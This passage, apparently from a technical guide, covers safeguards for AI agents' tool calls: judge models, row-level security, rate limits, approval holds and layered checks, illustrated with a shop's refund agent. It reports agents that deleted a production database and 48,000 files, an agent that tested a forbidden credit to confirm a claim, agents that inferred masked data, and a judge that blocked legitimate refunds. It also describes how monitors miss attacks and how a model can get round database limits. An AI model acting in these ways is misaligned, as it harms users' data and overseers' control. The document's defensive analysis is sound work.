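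Tool-Guard uses handwritten rules to compare a call's arguments with the database and earlier tool results, but doesn't read the conversation. Policy-Guard prompts a language model from the same family as the agent. The model reads the policy, the whole conversation, the tool results and a checklist for the tool being called, and marks each requirement as met or not met. It is prompted to trust values confirmed by tools over a customer's claims.

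These are averages for six agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | No check | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Attacks that led to a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Success on legitimate tasks | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Legitimate conversations with a blocked call | n/a | 2.6% | 24.7% |
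| Legitimate conversations in which an authorised call was never approved | n/a | 0% | 8.1% |

The second row is a better measure of a filter than the overall failure rate, which also counts attacks where the agent did nothing forbidden but failed to complete the permitted alternative. These made up 22% to 23% of attacks in all three conditions, and a filter that only blocks calls can do little to reduce them.

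Policy-Guard stopped slightly more illicit actions, but a gap of 1.8 points is weak evidence with only 17 types of scenario. There is clearer evidence that it hindered honest customers. Over the 1,242 legitimate conversations, it blocked authorised calls 322 times. In 175 of these cases it approved the call later, often after the agent had completed a missing step such as asking for confirmation. The other 147 blocks occurred in 101 conversations, and the agent failed the task in 100 of those conversations.

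In one such conversation, the customer's account already showed that the shop had approved a refund without a return. The agent read out the details and the customer agreed. Policy-Guard identified the approval but blocked the refund three times for lack of proof that anyone had reviewed the claim. Under the shop's policy, the approval entry is that proof. A policy written for a judge should therefore state which record satisfies each requirement.

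The checklist made the judge stricter. In a test with Claude Opus 4.8, removing the checklist cut the share of legitimate conversations with a blocked call from 15.5% to 4.8%. The failure rate under attack rose only from 25.3% to 26.5%.

Tool-Guard had no such false blocks, but it can't detect the reset link to the lost inbox. It also missed no-return refunds that matched an approval on file but that the customer requested for a reason the policy doesn't allow. In both cases, whether the call is wrong depends on the conversation.

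### Judges in deployed products

Google offers companies that run agents a service that checks the agents' tool calls. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the preview version from November 2026. A company writes rules in plain language, and a language model checks each proposed call against those rules and the user's request. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the service denies any call that fails either check.

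In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company, so the judge blocks an email that would send them to an outside investor. When a document contains a hidden instruction to delete drafts, the judge blocks that too, because the user didn't ask for any deletions.

Comparing a call with the user's request can't stop a dishonest customer, so a refund agent would depend on the written rules. Google warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run, in which the service records its decisions without enforcing them. The service doesn't check streamed responses, which applications receive piece by piece, so an agent that uses streaming would bypass it.

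Anthropic and OpenAI use judges to approve actions by their coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode lets some actions through without a judge, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. A fast classifier answers yes or no for each remaining action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model checks the action again and reasons before deciding.

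| Test | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 real actions, the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, rather than the measured 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

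*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, a separate agent that replaces the user's approval. It reviews actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the coding agent runs. The sandbox's own limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it reviews and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The approval rate doesn't measure how often Auto-review is wrong, so a rate of 99% would be reassuring if about 1% of the reviewed actions were dangerous but alarming if 5% were.

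### The case for and against judges

The best argument for a judge is that the person it replaces may barely check the calls. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or refused the agent's actions. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5% of the time. The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code, but Claude Code's users also approve 97% of requests in normal use.

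Testing can also improve judges. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with artificial dangerous actions, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. It also fell on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

Critics cite much worse results when it is unclear what the user has authorised. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. This account is second-hand, and the scenarios probably contained far more borderline cases than ordinary work, but the result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier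 has trouble judging consent.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides only limited evidence about how well judges work. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was already only 0.09% without the extra safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox rather than the reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

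### How many alarms are real

As with injection detectors, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a shop's agent makes 100,000 calls, of which 100 are illicit, and a judge detects 95% of the illicit calls but wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It flags 95 illicit calls and 999 legitimate ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

If a share $\pi$ of calls is illicit, the judge detects a share $d$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of legitimate calls, the share of alarms that are real is

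$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

The next table applies the same calculation to the error rates reported above, again assuming 100 illicit calls in 100,000. These rates come from other kinds of work, so they only illustrate the scale of the problem.

| Judge | Illicit calls caught | Legitimate calls stopped | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
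| TS-Guard on AgentDojo | 90 | about 7,400 | 1.2% |
| Claude Code, fast stage only | 93 | about 8,500 | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | about 400 | 17% |

The second stage of Claude Code's classifier removes about 8,100 false alarms but also loses ten detections. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an illicit call can do. A shop might accept the lost detections for emails about delivery times but not for large payments.

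Sending fewer harmless calls to the judge also helps. Suppose rules can settle 90,000 of the calls, and the remaining 10,000 include all 100 illicit ones. The judge with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would still catch 95 illicit calls but stop only 99 legitimate ones, so about half of its alarms would be real. In the shop, the judge needs to check emails that the agent wrote freely, but not standard refund confirmations from a template.

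### When the judge makes the same mistake as the agent

A judge is useful only if it notices the agent's mistakes. The chance that an illicit call runs is

$$P(\text{agent writes it}) \times P(\text{judge approves it} \mid \text{agent wrote it}).$$

If an agent writes an illicit call in 5% of attacks and the judge independently misses 10% of such calls, 0.5% of attacks succeed. But if whatever misled the agent also misleads the judge 60% of the time, 3% succeed. A judge's miss rate on a general test set can therefore be lower than its miss rate on the agent's actual illicit calls. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of artificial data leaks but 17% of the real actions in which its agent had gone too far. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap, but it does show why teams should test a judge on their own agent's mistakes.

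Using the same model to write and check a call makes shared errors more likely. If the model misreads a refund rule when writing the call, it may misread the rule again when checking it. In the PCC-SQL comparison, a model that checked its own database queries still let through violations in 13% of cases. Policy-Guard's judge also came from the agent's model family. It blocked calls in 27% to 41% of legitimate conversations with the three open-weight models, but in only 16% to 17% with the three frontier models. That test changed the agent and judge together, so it can't show whether a weak agent would do better with a strong judge.

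Changing the judge's model may help, but two different models can still be misled by the same false story if they read the same text. Giving the judge different information is a more direct remedy. In one TACT-Bench conversation, a customer claimed that a supervisor had approved store credit and that the agent's records must be out of date. The agent issued the credit to see whether the system would allow it, then treated the success as proof of the approval. A judge that reads the current account record, without the agent's reasoning, has much less basis for accepting the claim.

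### Time, cost and what to do with an alarm

TS-Guard took an average of 1.36 seconds per check, GPT-4o took 1.98, and AGrail, a more elaborate checklist-based system, took 8.75. Dana would hardly notice one extra second before a refund, but checking every call would considerably slow an agent that makes hundreds of them. Policy-Guard checks only calls that change data, and it added an average of 0.91 model calls per conversation and never more than six. A shop would also need to check some calls that only read data.

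Feedback also makes the agent's input longer. In the AgentDojo tests, TS-Flow increased input length by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for the Qwen agent. Both agents needed fewer steps per task, probably because they spent less time following injected instructions.

When the checker flags a call, the application can refuse it and let the agent try again, or hold it for a person to review. Refusal works well when a permitted alternative exists. Claude Code tells its agent why the call was refused and instructs it not to work around the refusal. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Without this limit, an agent that keeps rewording a forbidden call might eventually get it approved, because a judge's verdicts can vary.

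If the shop held every flagged call for a person to review, the 1,094 alarms in the first example would take about 36 hours at two minutes each. The reviewers might also become careless, since more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. The shop should therefore reserve human review for calls that are both suspicious and hard to reverse, such as an email that seems to contain another customer's details. The reviewer should see the exact text, the relevant records and the rule in question.

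A judge can also fail to return a usable verdict. Policy-Guard approved 22 calls in one set of runs because its judge returned an error or unreadable output. The application should hold a refund when this happens, perhaps after one retry, just as it should when a rule check crashes.

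## Limiting calls, rows and effects at execution

Suppose Dana asks for every order on the street and the model writes a query for them. The rule check passes the query because a developer forgot a test, and the judge passes it by mistake. The database can still keep the neighbours' orders out of the result if it has its own limits. These limits apply to every call that reaches the database, whatever its arguments and whichever checks it passed or bypassed.

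### Row-level security for the orders table

Row-level security is a database rule that restricts which rows a session can read or change, whatever query it sends. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the shop could protect its orders like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO shop_customers
  USING (customer_login = current_user);

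GRANT SELECT (order_id, item, paid, refunded, customer_login)
  ON orders TO shop_customers;
```

Each customer has a database role, such as `dana`, which belongs to the group `shop_customers`. After Dana signs in, the application opens a connection under that role, so `current_user` is `dana`. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database tests each row against the policy before it applies the query's own conditions, except that some functions guaranteed not to leak data may run first. A query for the whole street therefore returns only Dana's orders. The database leaves out order 1043 without reporting an error.

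This works only if the model cannot change the identity in the policy. A large shop may not want a database role for every customer. A common alternative is one shared role, with the customer's number in a session setting that the policy reads. That is safe if the application writes the SQL and the model supplies only an order number. If the model writes the SQL, its query can call PostgreSQL's `set_config` function to change the setting to a neighbour's number and read that neighbour's orders. Separate roles have a similar weakness if the application connects as an administrator and then switches to `dana`, because the model's SQL can switch back with `RESET ROLE`.

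Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always see every row, and so does the table's owner unless the owner sets `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. An application's role owns the tables it created, so a correct policy can have no effect on an agent that connects with that role. PGXN's *Agentic AI guardrails*, a document from a directory of PostgreSQL extensions, lists separate low-privilege roles for agents together with the `FORCE` option. The agent's role also shouldn't have permission to `TRUNCATE`, which empties a table and ignores row policies.

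Adding a policy can weaken the protection, because PostgreSQL by default shows a row if any one policy allows it. If a developer later adds a policy that lets every role read all orders for a sales report, Dana's role can read them too. The shop can prevent this by repeating the ownership condition in a policy marked `RESTRICTIVE`, which every row must also satisfy.

Row policies leave two smaller gaps. Uniqueness checks ignore them, so an agent allowed to insert orders could try number 1043 and learn from the error that it is taken, even if it can't read that order. A policy that looks up permissions in a second table can also use an outdated value. In a PostgreSQL example, an administrator lowers a user's access level and updates a secret in the same transaction, but the user can still read the new secret. The `orders` policy avoids this problem by using only values in the row itself.

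### Limits on columns, time and changes

The `GRANT` in the example covers five columns. If a query uses any other column, such as staff notes, PostgreSQL rejects the whole query. It also rejects `SELECT *`, so the agent has to name the columns it wants. The role is also read-only, because it has no permission to insert, update or delete.

Read-only access does not by itself limit who may read what. Platonov and Turner (2026), in *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, describe an assistant with read-only access to their company's internal database. When someone asked it for the active peer review assignments, it returned the written feedback, the scores and the reviewers' names, which the person hadn't asked for.

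PostgreSQL also has settings for query timeouts and read-only transactions, and PGXN lists both as protections for agents. However, a session can change these settings, so a model that writes SQL can turn them off. Withholding write permissions is a more reliable way to make a role read-only. For timeouts, the application can time each query itself and cancel slow ones over a second connection. A timeout keeps one query from slowing the database for everyone, but it does little for privacy, since a fast query can return a lot of data.

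A row cap limits how many rows one call returns. To cap results at 50, the application can request at most 51 rows, pass on 50 and use the last only to check whether there are more. It should tell the model when it has cut a result short, because the agent might otherwise report that a customer has exactly 50 orders. The application also needs to limit the size of the result, because SQL can join text from many rows into one. A query with `string_agg(address, '; ')` could return 40,000 addresses in one row.

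For changes, the application can count the affected rows before it makes the change permanent:

```
begin transaction
  n = run(change)          # the database reports the number of rows
  if n > 1:
    roll back
    refuse("this change affects more than one order")
commit
```

With this limit, a faulty condition that would have marked 40,000 orders as refunded changes none of them. The application has to control the transaction, and it should run one statement at a time so that the model can't add its own `commit`. The row count can be too low because it leaves out rows that the database changes automatically. For example, deleting one customer may count as one row but also remove hundreds of linked orders. A rollback restores only the database, so the application should send emails and payments after the transaction has succeeded.

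### Rate limits and row budgets

Most rate limits use a method called a token bucket, whose tokens have nothing to do with the model's. The bucket holds at most $B$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per minute until it is full. Each call uses up one token, and the application refuses calls while the bucket is empty. Over $t$ minutes, an agent can use the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, at most $B$, and those added since, at most $rt$. The number of calls is therefore at most

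$$B + rt.$$

Suppose the shop sets $B = 10$ and $r = 6$, with a cap of 50 rows per call. In an hour, the agent can make up to $10 + 6 \times 60 = 370$ calls and read up to $370 \times 50 = 18{,}500$ rows. Even with a limit of six calls a minute, an attacker could copy a small shop's order history in an afternoon.

| Limit | Most rows in one hour | Most rows in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit and row cap | 18,500 | 432,500 |
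| The same, with a budget of 200 rows per session | 200 per session | 200 per session |

A rate limit alone does not bound disclosure, because $rt$ grows for as long as the attacker continues. Lowering the rate is a poor remedy because, to stay within 200 rows an hour at 50 rows a call, the shop could allow only four calls an hour, and one complicated refund might need more. A 200-row budget would stop an agent collecting full pages after four calls but allow Dana 200 lookups, since each of hers returns one row.

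The application should reserve rows before a query runs and release the unused ones afterwards. If it only counted rows at the end, ten simultaneous calls could all pass the check before any rows were counted, and return 500 rows in total. It should also count by customer and day as well as by session, or an attacker could get another 200 rows by opening a new chat. Someone with many accounts can still get around these limits, which is a reason to monitor the agent's total too.

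The total amount refunded should have its own limit. If every earlier check failed and only the €500 limit per refund remained, 370 calls could pay out €185,000 in an hour. The payment service can stop automatic refunds at a daily total and send further requests to staff. A separate, much lower limit for each customer would prevent one attacker from using up the whole daily allowance.

Rate limits are still useful against overload. TutorialEdge's *MCP Server Security in Go* describes a model stuck in a loop, calling the same tool hundreds of times a minute. The tutorial adds a five-second timeout and a limit of roughly 30 calls a minute, and returns an error that the model can recover from. But its token bucket holds 30 tokens, so by the formula above, a full bucket permits up to 60 calls in the first minute.

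The "MCP" in that title is the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers, the programs that provide the tools, to validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. The November 2024 version, Model Context Protocol (2024), had the same four requirements. *Tools* only recommends that the applications calling these servers ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, set timeouts and keep logs.

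The rate-limit requirement is a single line that gives no number and doesn't mention rows, so a server that allows 18,500 rows an hour can comply. The 2026 version also has no session at the protocol level, so a server enforcing a session budget has to count against something else, preferably the authenticated customer. If it counts against an identifier from the model's arguments, it must check on every call that the identifier belongs to that customer. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the revision as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators.

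### A database deleted in one call

Limiting the number of calls does not prevent damage that a single call can do. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

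The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume turned out to hold the live database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules and that Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Customers lost reservations, and some rental companies could not find the records of people who had come to pick up their cars.

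Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident from Railway's side. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. A volume deleted in Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway recovered the data, and it keeps disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups.

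A rate limit of one call per hour would have let this call through. A token restricted to the test environment would have stopped it, and the delay would have made it easy to undo. The token restriction and the delay both work inside the provider's system, so they apply even when an agent bypasses approved tools, as this one did by sending its request directly instead of using the tools Railway had built for agents.

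*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A limit on the number of deleted files would have stopped the agent early, whatever method it used. A limit on calls would have helped only if the agent spread the deletions over many calls.

### Holding irreversible calls for approval

When a single call can do lasting damage, the system that executes it can hold it until a person approves. *Agent tool governance*, a test feature of GitLab's software development platform, applies such rules just before a tool runs. It sorts tools by whether they read, write or delete, and lets administrators decide how freely each tool can run.

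These categories don't quite match whether an effect can be undone. An email counts as a write but can't be taken back, while a deletion with a 48-hour delay is easy to reverse. The shop would hold large refunds and emails with unusual content for approval, and let order lookups and saved drafts go ahead without it.

Millstone and colleagues set out what a held call needs in order to be safe:

- The approver decides through a channel that the agent can neither read nor write to.
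- The application stores the complete call, and approval releases exactly that call. If the agent wants to change the amount, it has to submit a new one.
- The call expires after a deadline. The first final decision counts, so a late approval cannot revive an expired call.
- The call takes effect only once, even if the system crashes halfway. One way to ensure this is to attach a unique reference, which the payment system uses to recognise a repeat.

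Their public prototype does only the first part of this. It holds a call without sending anything to the backend but cannot resume it after approval, so their experiments don't test the rest. If the approval service fails, the call should stay held. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) also pairs irreversible effects with confirmation and with execution that stops when something goes wrong.

Reviewers become careless when they see too many requests, as the trials of Claude Code's approval prompts showed. For calls that are common and rarely wrong, a delay is often better than an approval step. The shop could hold outgoing emails for ten minutes so that Dana or a member of staff can cancel them. This only works if someone notices the mistake in time, so a refund of several thousand euros should still wait for approval.

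### Controlling both the call and the result

Row-level security depends on the database. Many tools reach their data through a web service that has no such feature, or the operator can't change its rules. Millstone and colleagues address this with Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a separate program between the agent and the service. Every call and every result passes through it:

1. The platform tells OBPE which agent is calling. The agent can't set this through its arguments.
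2. OBPE translates the call into an action, a resource and a set of fields, then permits it, refuses it or holds it.
3. If it permits the call, it can narrow it first, for example by adding a condition to a query, lowering the row limit or removing fields that the agent may not change.
4. The service runs the narrowed call under a credential that the agent never receives.
5. OBPE removes forbidden rows from the result, then forbidden fields. It masks some of the remaining values and searches the text for patterns such as passwords. The model reads only what is left.

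An agent's own policy can narrow the access that the data owner's policy allows, but can't widen it. Suppose the shop's data team allows agents to read an order's number, item, price and address, up to 100 rows at a time. The support team's policy for its agent lists the number, item, price and staff notes, for the signed-in customer only, up to 50 rows at a time. The agent can then read the number, item and price of that customer's orders, up to 50 rows at a time. It can't read the staff notes, even though the support team listed them, because the data team's policy doesn't allow it.

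In general, let $\mathcal{T}(S)$ be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy $S$ allows, and $\mathcal{T}(S, A)$ the set allowed once the agent's policy $A$ applies too. Then

$$\mathcal{T}(S, A) \subseteq \mathcal{T}(S).$$

Millstone and colleagues prove this under several conditions, including that no call can bypass OBPE and that the software correctly identifies every field. They can't prove that the owner chose the right ceiling.

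The experiment ran 71 tasks on the mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, three times in each of 17 set-ups, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A trial counted as a trace failure if any of the three events listed directly below the "trace failure" row in the table occurred. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

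| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

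The prompt rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but hardly changed what they read or did. Most of the 57.6% are cases where the model read something it shouldn't have but didn't repeat it. An operator who cares only about the final answer would see a much smaller gain from OBPE, from 3.7% to 0.2%. The larger figure still matters to a shop, because a dishonest customer can keep questioning an agent that has already read a neighbour's address.

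Some groups of similar tasks were much larger than others, but with each group weighted equally, OBPE still reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9). On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its requests for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 74.9% of completed runs with only the prompt rules and in 0.9% with OBPE.

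The drop in fulfilled tasks, from 79.1% to 60.9%, is partly intended, because the policy required OBPE to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two, and the agents could not complete any of those twelve. Their completion rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where OBPE narrowed the exchange and 90.0% on the five where it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work, and the mock systems were simpler than real ones. The mock software also mishandled some combined queries, but excluding the affected trials changed the 41.2-point reduction only to 40.5 points.

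Millstone and colleagues then added the protections one layer at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules.

| Protections | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Allowed work fulfilled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing calls, narrowing queries and filtering rows | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| The same, and removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| The same, and masking values and blocking writes to certain fields | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
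| The same, and masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With row-level security alone (the first row), more than half of the trials still failed, often because a record the agent was allowed to read contained a field it was not allowed to read. Masking patterns in text prevented the remaining failures in this test, where the secrets were credentials with a recognisable form. It would not find text without such a form, such as the sentence about the neighbour's kettle.

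In another set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each message from the agent and could replace it. Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of these trials, compared with none under OBPE. This comparison somewhat favours OBPE, because a reviewer that acts after the tools have run cannot prevent two of the three events that count as failures. But the agents also completed fewer tasks, 58.7% compared with 66.2%, because the reviewer sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal. The reviews required 930 more model calls than OBPE, which added none.

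To remove a field from a result, OBPE needs a description of the fields the result contains. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers described the format of their results. Someone would therefore have to write and maintain descriptions for most existing tools.

### What permitted results can reveal together

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the final answer contained an exact email address that the model had never read. The agent had worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual address format, both of which it was allowed to see. In some of these trials, the agent gave the address while explaining why it could not disclose it. No filter on tool calls can prevent this, because the agent didn't need a forbidden call to work out the address.

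Another agent obtained information about email addresses from row counts. OBPE masked the addresses in the results but let the agent use them in search conditions. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. The automatic measure recorded no failure because no complete address appeared. PostgreSQL's column permissions would have blocked these searches, because a role needs permission to read a column even to use it in a condition. They would also have prevented the agent from looking up a customer by email address.

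A few counts can reveal a hidden number exactly. Suppose the shop gives its analysts an agent that hides what each customer spends in a year but can search by that amount. An analyst asks how many customers at 12 Mill Lane spent €5,000 or more. If one customer lives there, the answer is 0 or 1, and it rules out half of the possible amounts. Each further question can halve the rest. With $N$ possible amounts, the analyst needs about

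$$\log_2 N$$

questions, rounded up. For whole amounts from €0 to €9,999, that is 14. Each answer is a single row, so the whole attack uses 14 rows of a 200-row budget.

Refusing to answer questions about small groups blocks this method, but it doesn't block the subtraction that revealed a colleague's salary in the earlier example. The total for all 40 customers on Mill Lane and the total for the 39 who don't live at number 12 both cover large groups, but subtracting the second from the first gives what the remaining customer spent. Millstone and colleagues compare their row-count case with the tracker problem, in which permitted statistics together reveal a protected fact. Database researchers described that problem in 1979.

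They suggest rounding the counts, setting a minimum group size and limiting queries based on the content of earlier ones, but they tested none of these. Rounding makes each answer less informative, so an attacker needs more of them. Limiting the number of answers gives a firmer bound. Five yes-or-no answers can separate the 10,000 possible amounts into at most 32 groups, which leaves a range of roughly €300. The limit has to cover all of an analyst's sessions, and two analysts who share their answers can still exceed it.

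Dana's agent doesn't need counts or free-form searches, so it can avoid most of this if `find_orders` accepts only an order number. The analysts' agent does need totals, but the shop can calculate these in advance, for example by month and region, and give the agent access only to the finished table. The analysts lose some flexibility, but they can no longer choose a group that differs from another by one customer.

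## Combining the stages and testing the result

The shop's agent fills in six arguments across its three tools, and no single stage can check them all. Checking who owns order 1042 requires a database lookup, which the decoder can't do, and that lookup can't detect whether an email gives away a neighbour's details. The shop therefore has to choose stages for each argument and then test the combination.

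### Choosing stages for each argument

For each argument, a developer can work through these steps:

1. If the shop's own code knows the value, remove the argument from the tool.
2. If the permitted values form a short list, put the list in the schema for the decoder to enforce, and test the finished call against the same list.
3. If the right value depends on the shop's records, look it up in a rule check, and make the database or payment service enforce the same limit.
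4. If the argument is free text, replace it with a template. If no template fits, use a model-based check.
5. If the call could do serious harm that nobody can undo, hold it for a person's approval, even if it has passed every other stage.

For the support agent, this gives:

| Argument | Tool design and decoder | Check on the finished call | Limit at execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | `card_on_order` is the only value | same list again | payment service refunds only the original card |
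| Order | Dana picks it from a menu | belongs to Dana, no unfinished refund | row-level security |
| Amount | a number | equals the amount owed | daily total, approval above €500 |
| Query | an order number only | belongs to Dana | row-level security, row budget |
| Recipient | code takes it from Dana's login | equals the address on the account | cap on emails per session |
| Body | a template where one fits | a judge for free text | ten-minute delay |

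Input screening has no column because it runs before any argument exists. It makes bad calls rarer, whichever argument they involve.

The destination is checked against the same list a second time because enforcement in the decoder can lapse without anyone noticing. vLLM doesn't enforce the schema when the model is free to answer in prose, some engines ignore certain limits, and a developer may switch to a provider that supports fewer limits. The second check adds almost no delay, since Shavit's deterministic check took a median of 5.7 microseconds per call. In the production version of their system, Millstone and colleagues write each agent's limits into the tool schemas it receives and still check every call.

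Repeating the test doesn't help if the list itself is wrong, as with the mistaken "any gift card" rule. Only a stage that applies its own rule instead of the list, such as a payment service that always refunds to the original card, would then stop a refund to an attacker's gift card.

### How misses combine

An illicit call takes effect only if every stage misses it. For three stages, with $M_i$ meaning that stage $i$ misses, the chance is

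$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2).$$

Suppose the stages miss 30%, 20% and 10% of illicit calls when tested separately. If their mistakes are independent, each stage misses the same share of the illicit calls that reach it as it did in separate tests, and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6% of illicit calls get through. But if the same text tends to get past all three, the calls that the first stage misses are harder to catch than average. If the second stage misses 40% of those and the third misses half of what remains, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% get through.

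| | Stage 1 misses | Stage 2 misses, of those | Stage 3 misses, of those | All miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Correlated | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6% |

The third stage alone would have missed 10%, so in the correlated case the other two together add little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that everyone recommends layers of defence without working out how much protection each layer adds.

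Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a filter made of 174 text patterns and several language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that a filter should block.

| Pair | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

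For two stages that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation. If the stages miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The two judges in the table have a correlation of about 0.43. Both were Claude models, but pairing judges from different companies helped little.

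A stage's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other stages. Yang extended the patterns with rules for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on a stricter count. The added rules gave a panel of three judges no extra protection, because the panel already caught every additional action they caught. The original patterns did catch some actions that such panels missed.

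Not every set of patterns will complement a judge well. The original patterns missed 46 of 87 actions involving cloud accounts and credentials, which they weren't written for. On risky shell scripts collected by another team, all the filters missed most cases, and the patterns' misses overlapped much more with the judges'. Yang's failure to detect a correlation also doesn't prove independence, and nobody was adapting attacks to the filters. The shop's refund check should share fewer misses with a judge than text patterns do, because it compares the call with records the judge may never read, but this is an untested guess.

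The stages should receive different information. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a probe to scan tool results and add a warning if the text looks like an injection. The classifier that later approves actions doesn't read those results, so a sentence hidden in a file can't directly fool both.

A person who approves calls is also a stage, and often a weak one. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In the example with independent stages, adding a reviewer with that refusal rate would lower the 0.6% only to about 0.5%. Hyrax, a developer blog, reports that in ordinary use people reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Reviewers may therefore do better when they judge a few complete cases than when they judge many single steps.

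### How false blocks add up

Legitimate calls have the opposite problem, because one mistaken stage is enough to stop them. If stage $i$ wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of legitimate calls, and the mistakes are independent, the chain blocks

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

Three stages that wrongly block 1%, 2% and 3% of legitimate calls together block 5.9% of them if their errors are independent. Overlap between the errors lowers the total, to as little as 3% if the third stage also blocks every legitimate call that the other two block.

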